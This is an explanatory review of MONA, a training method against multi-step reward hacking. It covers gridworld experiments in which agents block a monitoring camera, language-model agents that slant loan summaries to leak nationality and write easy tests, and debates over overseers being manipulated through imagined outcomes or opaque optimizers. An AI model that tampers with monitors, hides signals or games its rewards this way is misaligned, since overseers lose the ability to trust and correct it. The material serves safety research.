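### Two steps, an older model and no sequel yet

These experiments give strong evidence that backward credit caused the cheating in the two tasks. Their best feature is that both agents received the same feedback, with only the rewards that reached the first step changed. The researchers also repeated each run and measured the outcome with information that neither agent had in training.

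Farquhar and colleagues chose the tasks because cheating was possible and easy to see. In their blog post, they write that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to get reward hacking to appear with simple RL training. They describe the tasks as *model organisms*, meaning that they produced a fault on purpose to study it, as biologists do with laboratory animals. This is a sensible way to test whether a remedy works, but it doesn't show how common the fault is or what drawbacks the remedy has on tasks where ordinary RL would have behaved well. Lindner conceded to Filan that nobody would really build a coding agent this way.

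The experiments also have only two steps. On a long task, approval has to guide an agent through hundreds of steps toward a distant result, and mistakes in one step carry over to the next. Here approval had to guide only the first step, which the model could already do tolerably well. Even before training, its tests were usually correct, if rather narrow, and its loan summaries were usable. MONA's improvement on the hidden programming tests probably came largely from the second step, which both methods train in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that MONA can keep an agent from learning a bad first step, but much weaker evidence that approval can teach it a good one.

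The age of the model also matters because these experiments had no agent that could plan across steps. In the programming task, the prompt told the agent to write code without any reasoning, so it had no space to work out a plan. Current agents reason at length before they act. One of them might realize in the first step that easy tests will earn it more reward in the second, as the agents in the July incident reasoned their way to an attack. MONA wouldn't use the later reward to reinforce that plan, but whether it would discourage the plan depends on how the grader judges the tests.

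Outsiders can check only part of the work. Farquhar and colleagues published their prompts, reward formulas and instructions for rebuilding the data, but some details of the RL procedure are proprietary. Their released code covers a small gridworld but not the language-model tasks.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a later test of MONA on language-model agents that act over many turns. The nearest thing to a follow-up, by Heath, reproduces the gridworld and contains no language model. Research on reward hacking in general has also been slow to address longer tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves multi-turn training to future work. It warns that hacking may get worse in that setting because a model can exploit its reward through a sequence of actions.

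Shah explained the lack of a follow-up in the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. The team had tried more realistic settings at the start, but struggled to get any multi-step RL working on language models. By the time that became easier, the core team had moved on to other work, so the lack of a follow-up isn't a sign that MONA failed on harder tasks. Lindner told Filan that anyone who takes this up should start from a task for which people want the best possible agent, then work out how to apply MONA to it. Unlike the test-writing and loan experiments, such a task would also show how much performance is lost by using MONA.

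## Gridworld experiments on how far ahead the agent optimizes

In a two-step episode, the optimization horizon can only be one step, as in MONA, or two, as in ordinary RL. Longer tasks allow many intermediate horizons, one of which might suit a developer whose MONA agent performs poorly and whose ordinary RL agent cheats. Farquhar and colleagues explored this range in Camera Dropbox, a small puzzle in which an agent can tamper with the camera that monitors it. The puzzle involves no language model. An episode can last 50 steps, and a computer can calculate the best action in every situation.

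### Blocking the camera

The agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes two boxes. The bottom left corner has a hole, and a camera in the bottom right corner points along the bottom row toward it. The designers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when the camera records a box going in, or after 50 steps.

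A box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view. The agent can leave one box there, push the other down the left-hand column into the hole, and then push in the first box as well. If the honest solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15, the observed reward is 0.94 for the honest solution and 1.85 for the hack. The ground-truth reward gives −1 for every box after the first, so the hack's ground-truth reward is −0.15.

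This is multi-step reward hacking because parking the box earns no reward itself but keeps the episode from ending after one box. As in the spreadsheet example, the agent disables a check and later exploits its absence.

The researchers calculated the approval for each move instead of having a person score it. They first found the best policy for the ground-truth reward, a policy that always pushes in one box and leaves the other. The approval for moving to a given state is the reward this policy could expect to collect from there. The overseer is in effect an expert who knows the puzzle perfectly and never cheats. To simulate a worse overseer, they added random errors with mean zero and standard deviation ε to these values.

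Even small errors in the overseer's scores can matter because most moves differ little in value. A step in the wrong direction usually wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, which lowers the move's value by 0.02. An overseer whose scores are typically off by 0.1 will therefore often prefer the wrong move. These errors are random, but a real overseer may consistently like the first step of a hack, as a lazy shop owner might like the spreadsheet. The experiment is a weaker test of that kind of error.

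### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

*M-step optimization* trains each action on the rewards from the next M steps and ignores everything after them. Farquhar and colleagues number M in two slightly different ways. Here, M counts the rewards that bear on an action, including its own, so M = 1 is MONA, and M equal to the length of the episode is ordinary RL. At step t, the agent learns to maximize the expected value of

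r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r(t+M−1) + approval for the last action in the window

Approval supplies the forecast for steps after the window ends. This forecast covers fewer steps as the window length M grows, and none once the window reaches the end of the episode.

Lowering γ also makes an agent more shortsighted, but a large enough distant reward can still outweigh a low score now, as in the bookkeeping example. If each step in running the shop is a month and M = 5, a December reward for invented sales, however large, adds nothing to the credit for suggesting the spreadsheet in March.

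That cutoff applies to direct reinforcement, but when M is greater than 1, rewards beyond it can still influence an action indirectly. With M = 3, December's reward helps train what the agent does in October. A change in that behavior may also change October's reward, which counts toward actions in August. Farquhar and colleagues find the overall effect hard to predict, but expect it to be more benign than optimizing for distant rewards directly.

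The main Camera Dropbox experiments used *value iteration* instead of training by trial and error. Value iteration first finds the best action in every situation when only one step counts, then uses those results to find the best action when two steps count, and so on for M rounds. It involves no exploration, so an agent can't miss a hack by chance.

### Failure, intended behavior and hacking

With exact approval, the MONA agent solved the puzzle as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, a third behavior appeared at short horizons, in which the agent failed to get any box into the hole. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to optimize to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

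The three regimes are easiest to explain without approval. In the earlier example, the honest solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15. If M is 5, every sequence of moves within the window gets the same 0.05 penalty, so the agent has no reason to approach a box. If M is between 6 and 14, the agent can get credit for one box but not both, and the honest solution is best. If M is 15 or more, the hack earns more reward. In the experiments, the change is gradual because each episode starts from a random arrangement, and some arrangements make the hack shorter.

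Without approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle at all. Surprisingly, they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9, nearly the value of the whole task). Farquhar and colleagues consider this consistent with their view that safety comes from myopic optimization and competence from approval. It also means that very noisy approval can be less safe than none, plausibly because random errors give high scores to some situations in which a box happens to block the camera.

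The researchers also tested larger grids, where both the intended solution and the hack took more steps. Both therefore needed longer horizons, and the overall pattern stayed the same. In another version, the grid had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could optimize without learning it. The range of safe horizons therefore depends on how much longer the hack is than the intended solution.

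These results demonstrate the tradeoff fairly cleanly, but the tradeoff is unusually neat in this puzzle because there is essentially one hack, and it always takes more steps than the honest solution. In many real tasks, the hack is quicker, as when someone invents a month's sales figures instead of making the sales.

### Training neural networks on the puzzle

The researchers repeated the comparison between MONA and ordinary RL using neural networks trained by trial and error with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, and approval without noise. Heath later read the final rates from the data they released. Under ordinary RL, the agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, they hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not rerun this training at full scale, and so confirmed what the original data contain but did not independently replicate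 the result. Heath's longest run lasted 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

MONA could prevent hacking either by keeping the agent from discovering the hack or by not rewarding the hack once the agent has discovered it. The difference matters because a capable model may have already learned hacks in earlier training or come up with them by itself.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that already hacked every time. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as MONA needed from scratch. Three runs gave similar results. Since the agent began with the hack, exploration can't explain the change, so the rewards must have caused it.

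This is encouraging for developers who discover a hack only after ordinary RL has established it, as OpenAI did in 2026. But the conditions were about as favorable as possible. The agent blocked the camera in every episode, so training had constant opportunities to correct it. The approval was also exact. A language model that cheats in one episode out of ten thousand would provide far fewer opportunities, and its overseer might not penalize the first step.

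### When looking further ahead earns less

It is tempting to treat the horizon as a dial that makes an agent more capable and less safe as it turns up. Farquhar and colleagues endorse this as a rule of thumb, but their counterexample with two paths shows that it can fail. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower one −1, 10 and −100:

| Horizon | Upper path, as counted | Lower path, as counted | Choice | Actual total |
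|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

Optimizing over the full episode always earns the highest possible total. The counterexample rules out the stronger claim that optimizing over a longer horizon always earns at least as much as optimizing over a shorter one.

It also means that shortening an agent's horizon can make it less safe. Suppose the upper path is a hack, and the designer would never endorse its final reward of 100. Agents with horizons of one or three steps take this path, but an agent with a horizon of two steps doesn't. A developer who found no hacking at two steps and shortened the horizon to one as a precaution would bring the hack back.

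The one-step agent here gets no approval feedback, and a sensible overseer might well prevent its mistake. Farquhar and colleagues also consider stumbling into a hack much less dangerous than searching for one. That seems right for elaborate frauds, but it is less reassuring for hacks that start with an ordinary convenience, such as moving the shop's records into a spreadsheet.

### Older reasons to shorten the horizon

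Well before MONA, researchers had found that an agent can get better results by looking less far ahead. Their reasons differ from MONA's concern with reward hacking, and the differences affect how a developer should choose a horizon.

One reason is that the agent may have a poor model of the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate from limited data what each action leads to, then plan as if the estimates were correct. They compared this to overfitting, in which a statistical model learns accidental features of its data. If γ is 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal depending on how the world works, so the planner has more ways to pick one that fits the errors in its model.

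Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, planning with discount factor γ when the true one is γ* loses no more than

(γ* − γ)·R / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(log(2SAP/δ) / (2n))

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, and it is zero when γ equals γ*. The second term is the loss from trusting a bad model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is therefore usually somewhere in the middle. The argument is most useful if P grows gradually with γ instead of jumping, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it appears to.

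Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged well below that and rose as the agent got more data. They found the same pattern on a larger problem, where a planning program's best search depth grew as it sampled more possible futures.

Overfitting can make an intermediate horizon work best, as a flawed reward can in Camera Dropbox. More data fixes overfitting but not a flawed reward, and an agent with a perfect model of the camera would be better at blocking it.

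A second line of work concerns imperfect advice about the future, which is closer to noisy approval. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, gave a learner an expert's estimates of future cost, as in AggreVaTe, and varied how many steps it optimized before relying on them. One step is enough if the estimates are exactly right, as with MONA's ideal overseer. If they are off by an amount e, a learner that optimizes one step can end up worse than the best policy by something on the order of

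e · γ / (1 − γ)

while for a learner that optimizes k steps, the shortfall is at most on the order of

e · γ^k / (1 − γ^k)

With γ at 0.9, the first expression is 9e. The second falls to about 1.4e when k is 5 and 0.5e when k is 10.

The one-step learner can do so badly because it may repeat a small mistake forever. Sun and colleagues imagine two rows of situations, a top row where steps have no penalty and a bottom row where each step has a penalty of 1. The expert's estimates make the bottom row look very slightly better. The learner follows them and chooses the bottom row at every step, taking the penalty each time. Looking further ahead would let it count some of the actual penalties.

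In the experiments with simulated robots, the estimates came from a limited set of demonstrations. On tasks with continuous movement, learners needed to optimize over about 20% to 30% of the episode to do well, and one-step learners learned very little. One-step learning worked better on simpler tasks, such as getting a car up a hill, where it did well on average.

This supports the finding in Camera Dropbox that worse approval requires a longer horizon, and it raises a problem for MONA on long tasks. If running the vending machine took 5,000 messages and the same fraction applied, the agent would have to optimize over 1,000 to 1,500 of them, which is easily long enough to carry out fraud. The fraction may not apply here, since a robot's steps are fractions of a second and a person judging an email can draw on much more than a few demonstrations. Still, the result suggests that rough approval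 with a one-step horizon may not be good enough.

The third reason is that human trainers praise more than they punish, as Knox and Stone (2012) observed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Across two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people gave more positive reward than negative. When rewards are mostly positive and a task ends at a goal, the agent may do better by never reaching the goal. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 when γ is 0.99, which can exceed any reward the trainer gives for finishing.

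Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They modeled how each of 19 people had rewarded the car, then trained agents on each model with different discount factors. Without discounting, the car never reached the top with any of the 19 models, which was the worst possible result. With γ at 0.99, it never reached the top with 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched agents trained without discounting on five of the models, and every agent was going in circles. The failing agents generally collected more predicted human reward than the successful ones, so this was a simple form of reward hacking.

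People had originally given these rewards to an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a farsighted agent differently. Knox and Stone later found that farsighted learning from human reward could succeed if the task no longer ended at the goal, so a short horizon is not the only remedy. Still, the earlier result is a good reason not to add up approval over a long episode. The formula for M-step optimization counts approval only once, at the end of the window, so an agent can't collect more of it by taking longer.

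### Choosing a horizon without knowing the hack

Jiang and colleagues chose γ by dividing the data into parts, planning with some of it and checking the resulting policy against the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data they tried. The same procedure would fail in Camera Dropbox, because the held-out episodes would contain the same flawed reward. The hack would score 1.85 and honest behavior 0.94, so the procedure would select a long horizon.

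A developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the observed reward, such as a few episodes that people investigate thoroughly or something like the hidden tests in the programming experiment. The sensible starting point is M = 1 with the best approval available. If the agent fails for lack of foresight, the developer can lengthen the horizon a little and investigate again. A rise in observed reward without a matching rise in the audited results is a reason to stop. Because of the counterexample, each horizon needs its own check, even if a longer one has already passed.

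Developers can estimate some limits in advance. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's *effective planning window* as the smallest number of steps an agent can consider, ignoring everything afterwards, and still act optimally. A developer could use a simulated task with a trustworthy reward to measure roughly how far ahead an agent must look to do honest work. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent loses by looking less far ahead.

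The length of the shortest hack is much harder to estimate. A developer could train agents with ordinary RL in a sealed copy of the environment and count the steps in the hacks the agents find. But this method misses any hack that no one recognizes, and a more capable agent may find a shorter one. Farquhar and colleagues say only that developers will need a conservative estimate.

That estimate should be based on how quickly an agent could carry out the hack, not on how long it took the first time. A three-month horizon could still allow the spreadsheet fraud, even though the fraud ran from March to November, because an agent could suggest the spreadsheet in October and invent the sales in November. It would need even less time if the owner had already set up a spreadsheet for some other reason.

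The horizon can also vary by situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a planner that looks less far ahead where errors in its model add up quickly. A developer could similarly use a one-step horizon for actions that affect records, permissions or monitoring, and a longer one for actions that affect stock and prices. This requires knowing which actions could weaken oversight, but that is easier than knowing how long every possible hack would take.

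Sometimes the shortest hack takes fewer steps than doing the task honestly. Any horizon long enough for the task then also allows the hack, so the developer has to improve the approval until the agent can do the task while planning fewer steps ahead.

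## How the approval signal is built, and when it lets reward hacking back in

The key variable for Farquhar and colleagues is how much approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves. More dependence generally brings a higher observed reward, but some of that reward may come from hacks. Predicting the final reward more accurately doesn't necessarily make approval better, since an overseer who scored steps by a perfect prediction would approve of the spreadsheet fraud.

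### Six ways to score a step

*Myopic Optimization with Approval* describes six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They differ in who finishes the task after the step being judged, and in whether anyone actually finishes it or someone only predicts what would happen.

| How the overseer scores a step | Who finishes the task | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether it would help the overseer's own plan | The overseer | In the overseer's head |
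| 2. Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The agent | In the overseer's head |
| 3. Asks a more powerful predictor | Either | In the predictor's forecast |
| 4. Takes over, finishes the task and scores the result | The overseer | In a simulator or in reality |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent | In a simulator |
| 6. Waits for the real result and credits it to earlier steps | The agent | In reality |

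In the most cautious version, the owner imagines taking over the shop right after the agent's step and approves the step if it would help them. A hack can't earn approval unless the owner would knowingly carry it out. But the agent can learn only steps that fit into plans the owner could complete, which removes much of the reason for using a more capable agent.

People can often recognize a useful step in a plan they couldn't carry out themselves. An owner who speaks no Korean might still approve of writing to a Korean supplier, knowing that the agent can handle the negotiations. So the overseer can instead predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of approval to be the right choice in many cases, and say their language-model experiments used it. That describes the loan monitor only loosely,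 since it just looked for mentions of nationality. The risk is that the overseer expects a good result from a plan whose later steps they would reject if they saw them.

The agent could also explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. This should help an overseer who doesn't understand the action, but it gives the agent more opportunity to win approval by persuasion within a single step.

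An overseer who is bad at forecasting can delegate it to a research team or to a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future result. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with the loan task, in which the agent summarizes an application and decides from the summary alone. Suppose the contract pays whatever reward the decision earns. With a neutral summary, it should trade at about 0.4, the most that fair decisions can earn on average. If traders notice that a summary's tone gives away the applicant's nationality, they will bid the price for a promising-sounding Welsh application up toward 1. The overseer sees only the high price and approves of the summary, which reinforces the discrimination.

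The market paid traders to predict accurately, which they did, but it didn't pay them to point out that the reward would come from cheating. Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if every trader, like the overseer, failed to notice the cheating, but that it could fail once some of them noticed. A research team could at least write a report on how it expects the result to happen, although the overseer would then have to trust the report.

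In the remaining constructions, someone finishes the task as a trial, and the resulting reward becomes the approval. If the owner takes over, as the expert does in AggreVaTe, the trial gives no credit for hacks that the owner is very unlikely to complete, such as inventing sales, but it can still reward a hack that the owner completes without realizing it. Suppose the agent's spreadsheet counts refundable bottle deposits as sales. An honest owner could enter the right figures every day and still report inflated profits. The trial would then give the spreadsheet a high score, because the reward depends on everything that happens, including the owner's own mistakes. An owner who only predicted the result wouldn't have expected the extra profits, because a prediction includes only what the owner thinks of.

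When the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator can accidentally be safer. For example, if a simulated shop leaves out the owner's access to the bank account, the agent gains nothing there by persuading the owner to stop checking. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but point out that a developer might as well run ordinary RL in the simulator.

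When models are trained on mathematics, a step is commonly scored by having a model finish the solution from that step many times and taking the share of correct final answers. MONA excludes such methods. This matters little in mathematics, where a model can't tamper with a known answer, but a great deal where the agent can affect how the result looks.

The least safe way to build the approval signal is for the overseer to wait until the real episode finishes and then credit the final reward to every step that led to it. Training on each step separately then doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the overseer passes the final reward back to earlier steps, just as ordinary RL does. The AI researcher Richard Ngo warned in 2020 that if a series of actions misleads an overseer who watches the whole series before scoring it, the overseer will approve of every action in it.

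### How much of the result can the overseer see?

Never letting the overseer see outcomes would cause some silly mistakes. In the comments on the MONA blog post, Shah considered an agent that books a restaurant table online. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent needed "Book". Shah therefore recommended letting the overseer see the immediate consequence of each action before scoring it, which "seems safe and should help avoid a bunch of dumb errors." Even without this, Shah expected that the agent would sometimes click the wrong link but not be useless, because the overseer sees the history of the task and can approve of going back.

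The control-incentive theorem supports this recommendation. A MONA agent already has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action, so showing that result to the overseer doesn't give the agent a reason to influence any later situation.

Still, the immediate result can mislead the overseer. Suppose the agent falsely tells a supplier that the shop will soon order ten times as much, and the supplier replies with a large discount. The shop's owner might object to the lie if shown only the email, but be pleased enough to let it pass if also shown the discount. Shah's recommendation is sensible for clicks and error messages, but riskier for steps whose immediate result is another person's reaction.

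Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on a result slightly further away. In the loan task, they trained agents with MONA using two kinds of approval for the summary. The first came from the usual language-model monitor. For the second, a frozen model (one not updated during training) read the summary and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval.

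This is close to having the overseer finish the task, except that the frozen model takes the overseer's place. The hack quickly came back, even though this setup seems fairly safe because the agent can't arrange a private code with a model that never learns. The agent learned to write more positively or negatively depending on nationality, and the tone swayed the frozen model's decisions. Changing only the nationality in an application changed the decisions. An agent trained with ordinary RL had learned a similar trick early in training, and MONA had blocked it as long as the monitor supplied the approval.

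Farquhar and colleagues call this a return of multi-turn reward hacking. One could also call it a single-step hack, since the agent only had to write one slanted summary, and the frozen model then made the later decision based on it. The short horizon did not prevent the hack because the first step's reward included the result of that decision.

The experiment covers one task with one yes-or-no secret, and a careful person might resist a slanted tone better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. But the frozen model wasn't malicious and hadn't been trained to cheat, so an overseer who finishes the task honestly can't be sure of avoiding the problem either.

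### Approving of an imagined future

Ngo's main argument in 2020 was about overseers who imagine the outcome instead of seeing it. In an example Filan put to Lindner, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer scores the first paragraph by imagining how the rest will turn out. If the book would become pro-AI propaganda, the overseer might imagine liking it, either because the propaganda would persuade them or because they picture a book that sells well and don't realize what it contains. They would then approve of the first paragraph, and training would reinforce the first step of a long manipulation.

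In this example, the overseer was fooled by the manipulation before it happened and counted the expected reward when approving the earlier step. The later reward itself did not reinforce that step.

Ngo thought this would be hard to avoid with a useful agent. To teach an agent a long task, the overseer has to work out which actions lead to valuable situations. If gaining money and influence does, approval will reward it, much as an outcome reward would. An overseer can disapprove of particular ways of gaining power, but a developer who notices those ways can also penalize them in ordinary RL.

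There is a mathematical side to this argument. Let M(s, a) be everything MONA trains on at one step, meaning the immediate reward plus approval. A developer can convert it into a reward for ordinary RL that has the same best policy:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest score available in the next situation. In the bookkeeping example, the bank connection scores 0.5 in March and allows at most 0.6 in December, while the spreadsheet scores 0.3 and allows 1.0. With γ at 1, the converted March reward is −0.1 for the bank connection and −0.7 for the spreadsheet. Ordinary RL adds the December rewards back and gets 0.5 and 0.3, which are MONA's scores.

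So a short horizon isn't safe in itself, because an ordinary RL agent with the right rewards would learn the same thing. But the conversion weakens the case for MONA less than it seems to, because the converted reward subtracts in March whatever the agent could gain in December, and a developer who doesn't know about the fraud wouldn't know to subtract the gain from it. MONA leaves out the December reward without anyone having to estimate it.

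Shah replied to Ngo at the time that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage catastrophic behavior than small errors in an outcome reward. Almost any simple outcome reward makes gaining power useful, whereas approval usually encourages it only if the overseer thinks it is right. Turner, although a critic of agents that aim for high marks, partly agreed, because a dangerous plan has many steps and the overseer would have to misjudge many of them in the same direction.

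Ngo answered that these judgments aren't independent, because the overseer scores every step by its contribution to the same imagined outcome. This seems to be the crux of their disagreement. An inattentive owner will score some steps of a fraud high and others low, so the plan will probably fail. But if the owner wrongly believes that the spreadsheet leads to an excellent December, he will score every step toward it too high. The Camera Dropbox experiment tested only random errors, like those of the inattentive owner.

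### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Lindner accepted that some policy could score best under MONA and still manipulate the overseer over many steps, but doubted that training would find it. Training moves a policy toward nearby behavior that scores a little higher, and an ordinary writer wouldn't earn extra approval for each small move toward propaganda. In Lindner's view, Ngo's argument starts with a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseer.

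Filan responded with a story in which each small move does earn extra approval. An AI makes chemicals for a person to judge, and by accident it makes one that feels pleasant and is mildly toxic to the brain. The person imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and treats that imagined thumbs-up as a reason to approve now. A slightly stronger version would score slightly higher, so training would gradually make the chemicals stronger.

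Filan admitted that the drug story was unrealistic, but Lindner couldn't explain why it wouldn't work on its own terms. Lindner said it depends on how often a step that earns approval now also happens to prepare for a hack. Lindner also noted that a person who watches a simulation of themselves taking a drug and then approving of it would be more suspicious than a person who has already taken it. That is an advantage over scoring the result afterwards, but the person in the story loses it by relying on the approval they expect to give instead of what they think now.

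In Filan's other example, which is easier to imagine, the AI sets up an *opaque optimizer*, something that pursues a target by means the overseer can't predict. It could be a computer program, a company or another person. In the shop, the agent might propose hiring a marketing agency and paying it for each new customer. The owner correctly predicts more customers, but can't predict that the agency will get them by sending spam in the shop's name. A rule against creating optimizers would be hard to apply because so many things count, and Filan said that even talking with friends is a bit like creating one.

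Filan argues that the danger comes from overseers who foresee the good result but not the bad route to it. In the spreadsheet example, an owner who foresees nothing thinks the spreadsheet slightly pointless and gives it 0.3. An owner who foresees everything, including the invented sales, gives it 0. But an owner whose forecasting software predicts record profits without explaining them might give it 0.9. This owner's approval is less safe than that of the owner who foresees nothing, and the forecasting would have to improve a lot more to make it safe again.

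If this is right, helping an overseer predict outcomes can backfire unless it also helps them understand why those outcomes happen. A cautious developer could tell overseers not to give credit for a predicted benefit if they can't describe its cause. The agent would then get no credit for some good ideas that nobody can yet explain, perhaps including the marketing agency.

Lindner agreed with the diagnosis but thought overseers would more often foresee both the result and the route, or neither. Lindner found it hard to imagine someone who predicts the future very well but misses the bad part of the route, except in cases like the prediction market. In the case of the opaque optimizer, Lindner said the overseer had in effect brought the outcome reward forward by approving of anything that pursued it. Designers have to avoid this, and Lindner didn't think the team had a general way to do so.

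Lindner's point about small changes is convincing for hacks that are rewarded only when every part is in place. A private code brings no reward until both the writer and the reader have learned it, so training has no gradual path toward it unless later rewards reinforce earlier steps. The point is weaker for hacks that get some approval even when half finished, as in the chemical story, and for agents that can think of a whole scheme at once. Although training changes a policy gradually, a language model can propose the marketing agency in its first week, and a single high score makes it more likely to do so again. Delegation is also a realistic case, since OpenAI had trained the main model in the July 2026 attack to work with other agents.

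### Two designs that treat outcomes differently

*Decoupled approval* is meant to keep an agent from benefiting when it tampers with its feedback. An agent that asks for feedback on the action it has just taken can benefit if that action corrupts the feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it picks separately. Training then reinforces the action it asked about.

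Suppose the owner enters scores in a form on the agent's computer, and the agent can alter the form so that every score comes out as 1. The owner would give honest work 0.5 and altering the form 0. If the agent asks about the action it took, altering the form earns 1 and honest work earns 0.5, so training reinforces the tampering. Now suppose the agent alters the form 10% of the time and chooses its question independently. The average scores are:

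- Honest work: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55
- Altering the form: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10

The altered form adds the same 0.1 to both averages, so the owner's real scores determine which is higher, and honest work still ranks first. This fails if the agent always tampers, because both scores are then 1, or if the altered form gives high scores only to tampering. The paper proves that the incentives stay aligned for a natural class of such corruptions, and reports that the method scales to complex 3D environments where tampering is possible.

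Uesato and colleagues compared agents trained with decoupled approval to otherwise identical agents that also optimized approval myopically but asked about their current action. MONA resembles the second kind, because its overseer scores the action the agent took. Its short horizon leaves an incentive to corrupt that score immediately, which decoupling would remove, at least when the corruption doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about. But approval in these experiments came from the value estimates of an agent whose feedback was safe from tampering. A human overseer would have to score actions that nobody has taken, without seeing even their immediate consequences.

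Decoupling also doesn't protect against reward hacking if the overseer bases approval on a trial of the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues consider their frozen-model experiment related to decoupled approval because a separate model determined the result, but the agent could still influence what that model did.

*Hindsight feedback* deliberately uses outcomes. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to address sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Before rating an answer, raters see a simulation of what would happen if someone acted on it. This reduced misleading answers, because an answer that sounds helpful may look much worse when raters see it lead to a bad decision.

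MONA's designers don't want raters to see outcomes, while Liang and colleagues do, because the two teams are worried about different mistakes. Suppose the agent's monthly summary leaves out an unpaid bill. An owner who scores the summary immediately gives it a high grade, but one who first sees a simulation of the next month, in which the supplier stops delivering, notices the problem and gives it a low grade.

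In the spreadsheet example, by contrast, seeing the outcome hides the problem, because the agent was able to change how the outcome looked. The owner finds the suggestion slightly pointless if they score it in March, but brilliant if they see December's record profits first.

Whether to show outcomes therefore depends partly on whether the agent could have influenced them. A few days of simulated deliveries after a summary may be fairly safe to show, but a year of bookkeeping by the same agent is not. It also depends on where the information comes from. A December bank statement would have exposed the fraud that the agent hid in its own spreadsheet. A simulation doesn't solve this problem if it reproduces the agent's false records.

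Heath describes a similar choice for an overseer in automated science. Rewarding experiments for statistically significant results encourages the selective analysis that produces false discoveries, but checking only that researchers followed their original plan may restrict them too much to discover anything.

Farquhar and colleagues think foresight is the safer choice for future superhuman systems, if other methods are used to catch single-step hacks such as sycophancy. That is reasonable if single-step hacks are easier to catch than multi-step ones. For a present-day chatbot that answers one question and takes no further action, hindsight seems better, because the agent has few later steps to manipulate and misleading answers are the main problem.

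### Approval from a trained model

People can't score every step of a large training run, so approval will often come from a model. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test which kinds of approval work best. Heath began testing this in Camera Dropbox, where an agent can block a camera and push in two boxes instead of one.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of situations and moves. One estimated the probability that the agent would go on to behave as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with a 60% chance of leading to intended behavior and a 10% chance of leading to a hack would score 0.5.

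The tests also included exact approval, approval with random errors and approval with systematic errors. Heath varied the horizon between one step and four, the number of training examples between 512 and 2,048, and how the classifiers were *calibrated*, meaning how their estimates were adjusted to match how often the predicted behavior occurs. The agent did not return to frequent hacking in any of the runs with learned approval.

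However, the agents also learned very little. In the best run, the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval, and its average ground-truth return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps without pushing in a box gets −0.5, so most episodes in the best run probably ran out of time.

That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, roughly 1/650 of the original training. An agent that can hardly get one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and get two in. Most settings were also run only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between them. Heath acknowledges that the safety might come from MONA or from approval too weak to teach the agent anything, and these results don't show which.

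Longer training would make the test more informative, and so would a comparison with agents trained by ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps. If the ordinary RL agents didn't hack either, the absence of hacking under learned approval would be very little evidence that learned approval prevents it. An even better test would be to start with an agent that already hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues did with exact approval, and see whether learned approval can replace the hack with the intended behavior.

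Heath's classifiers also had an advantage many real overseers would lack, because one was trained specifically to recognize moves that lead to a hack. MONA is supposed to work when nobody knows what the hack looks like. A harder test would train the approval model only on how promising each move seemed to a person who had never thought of blocking the camera.

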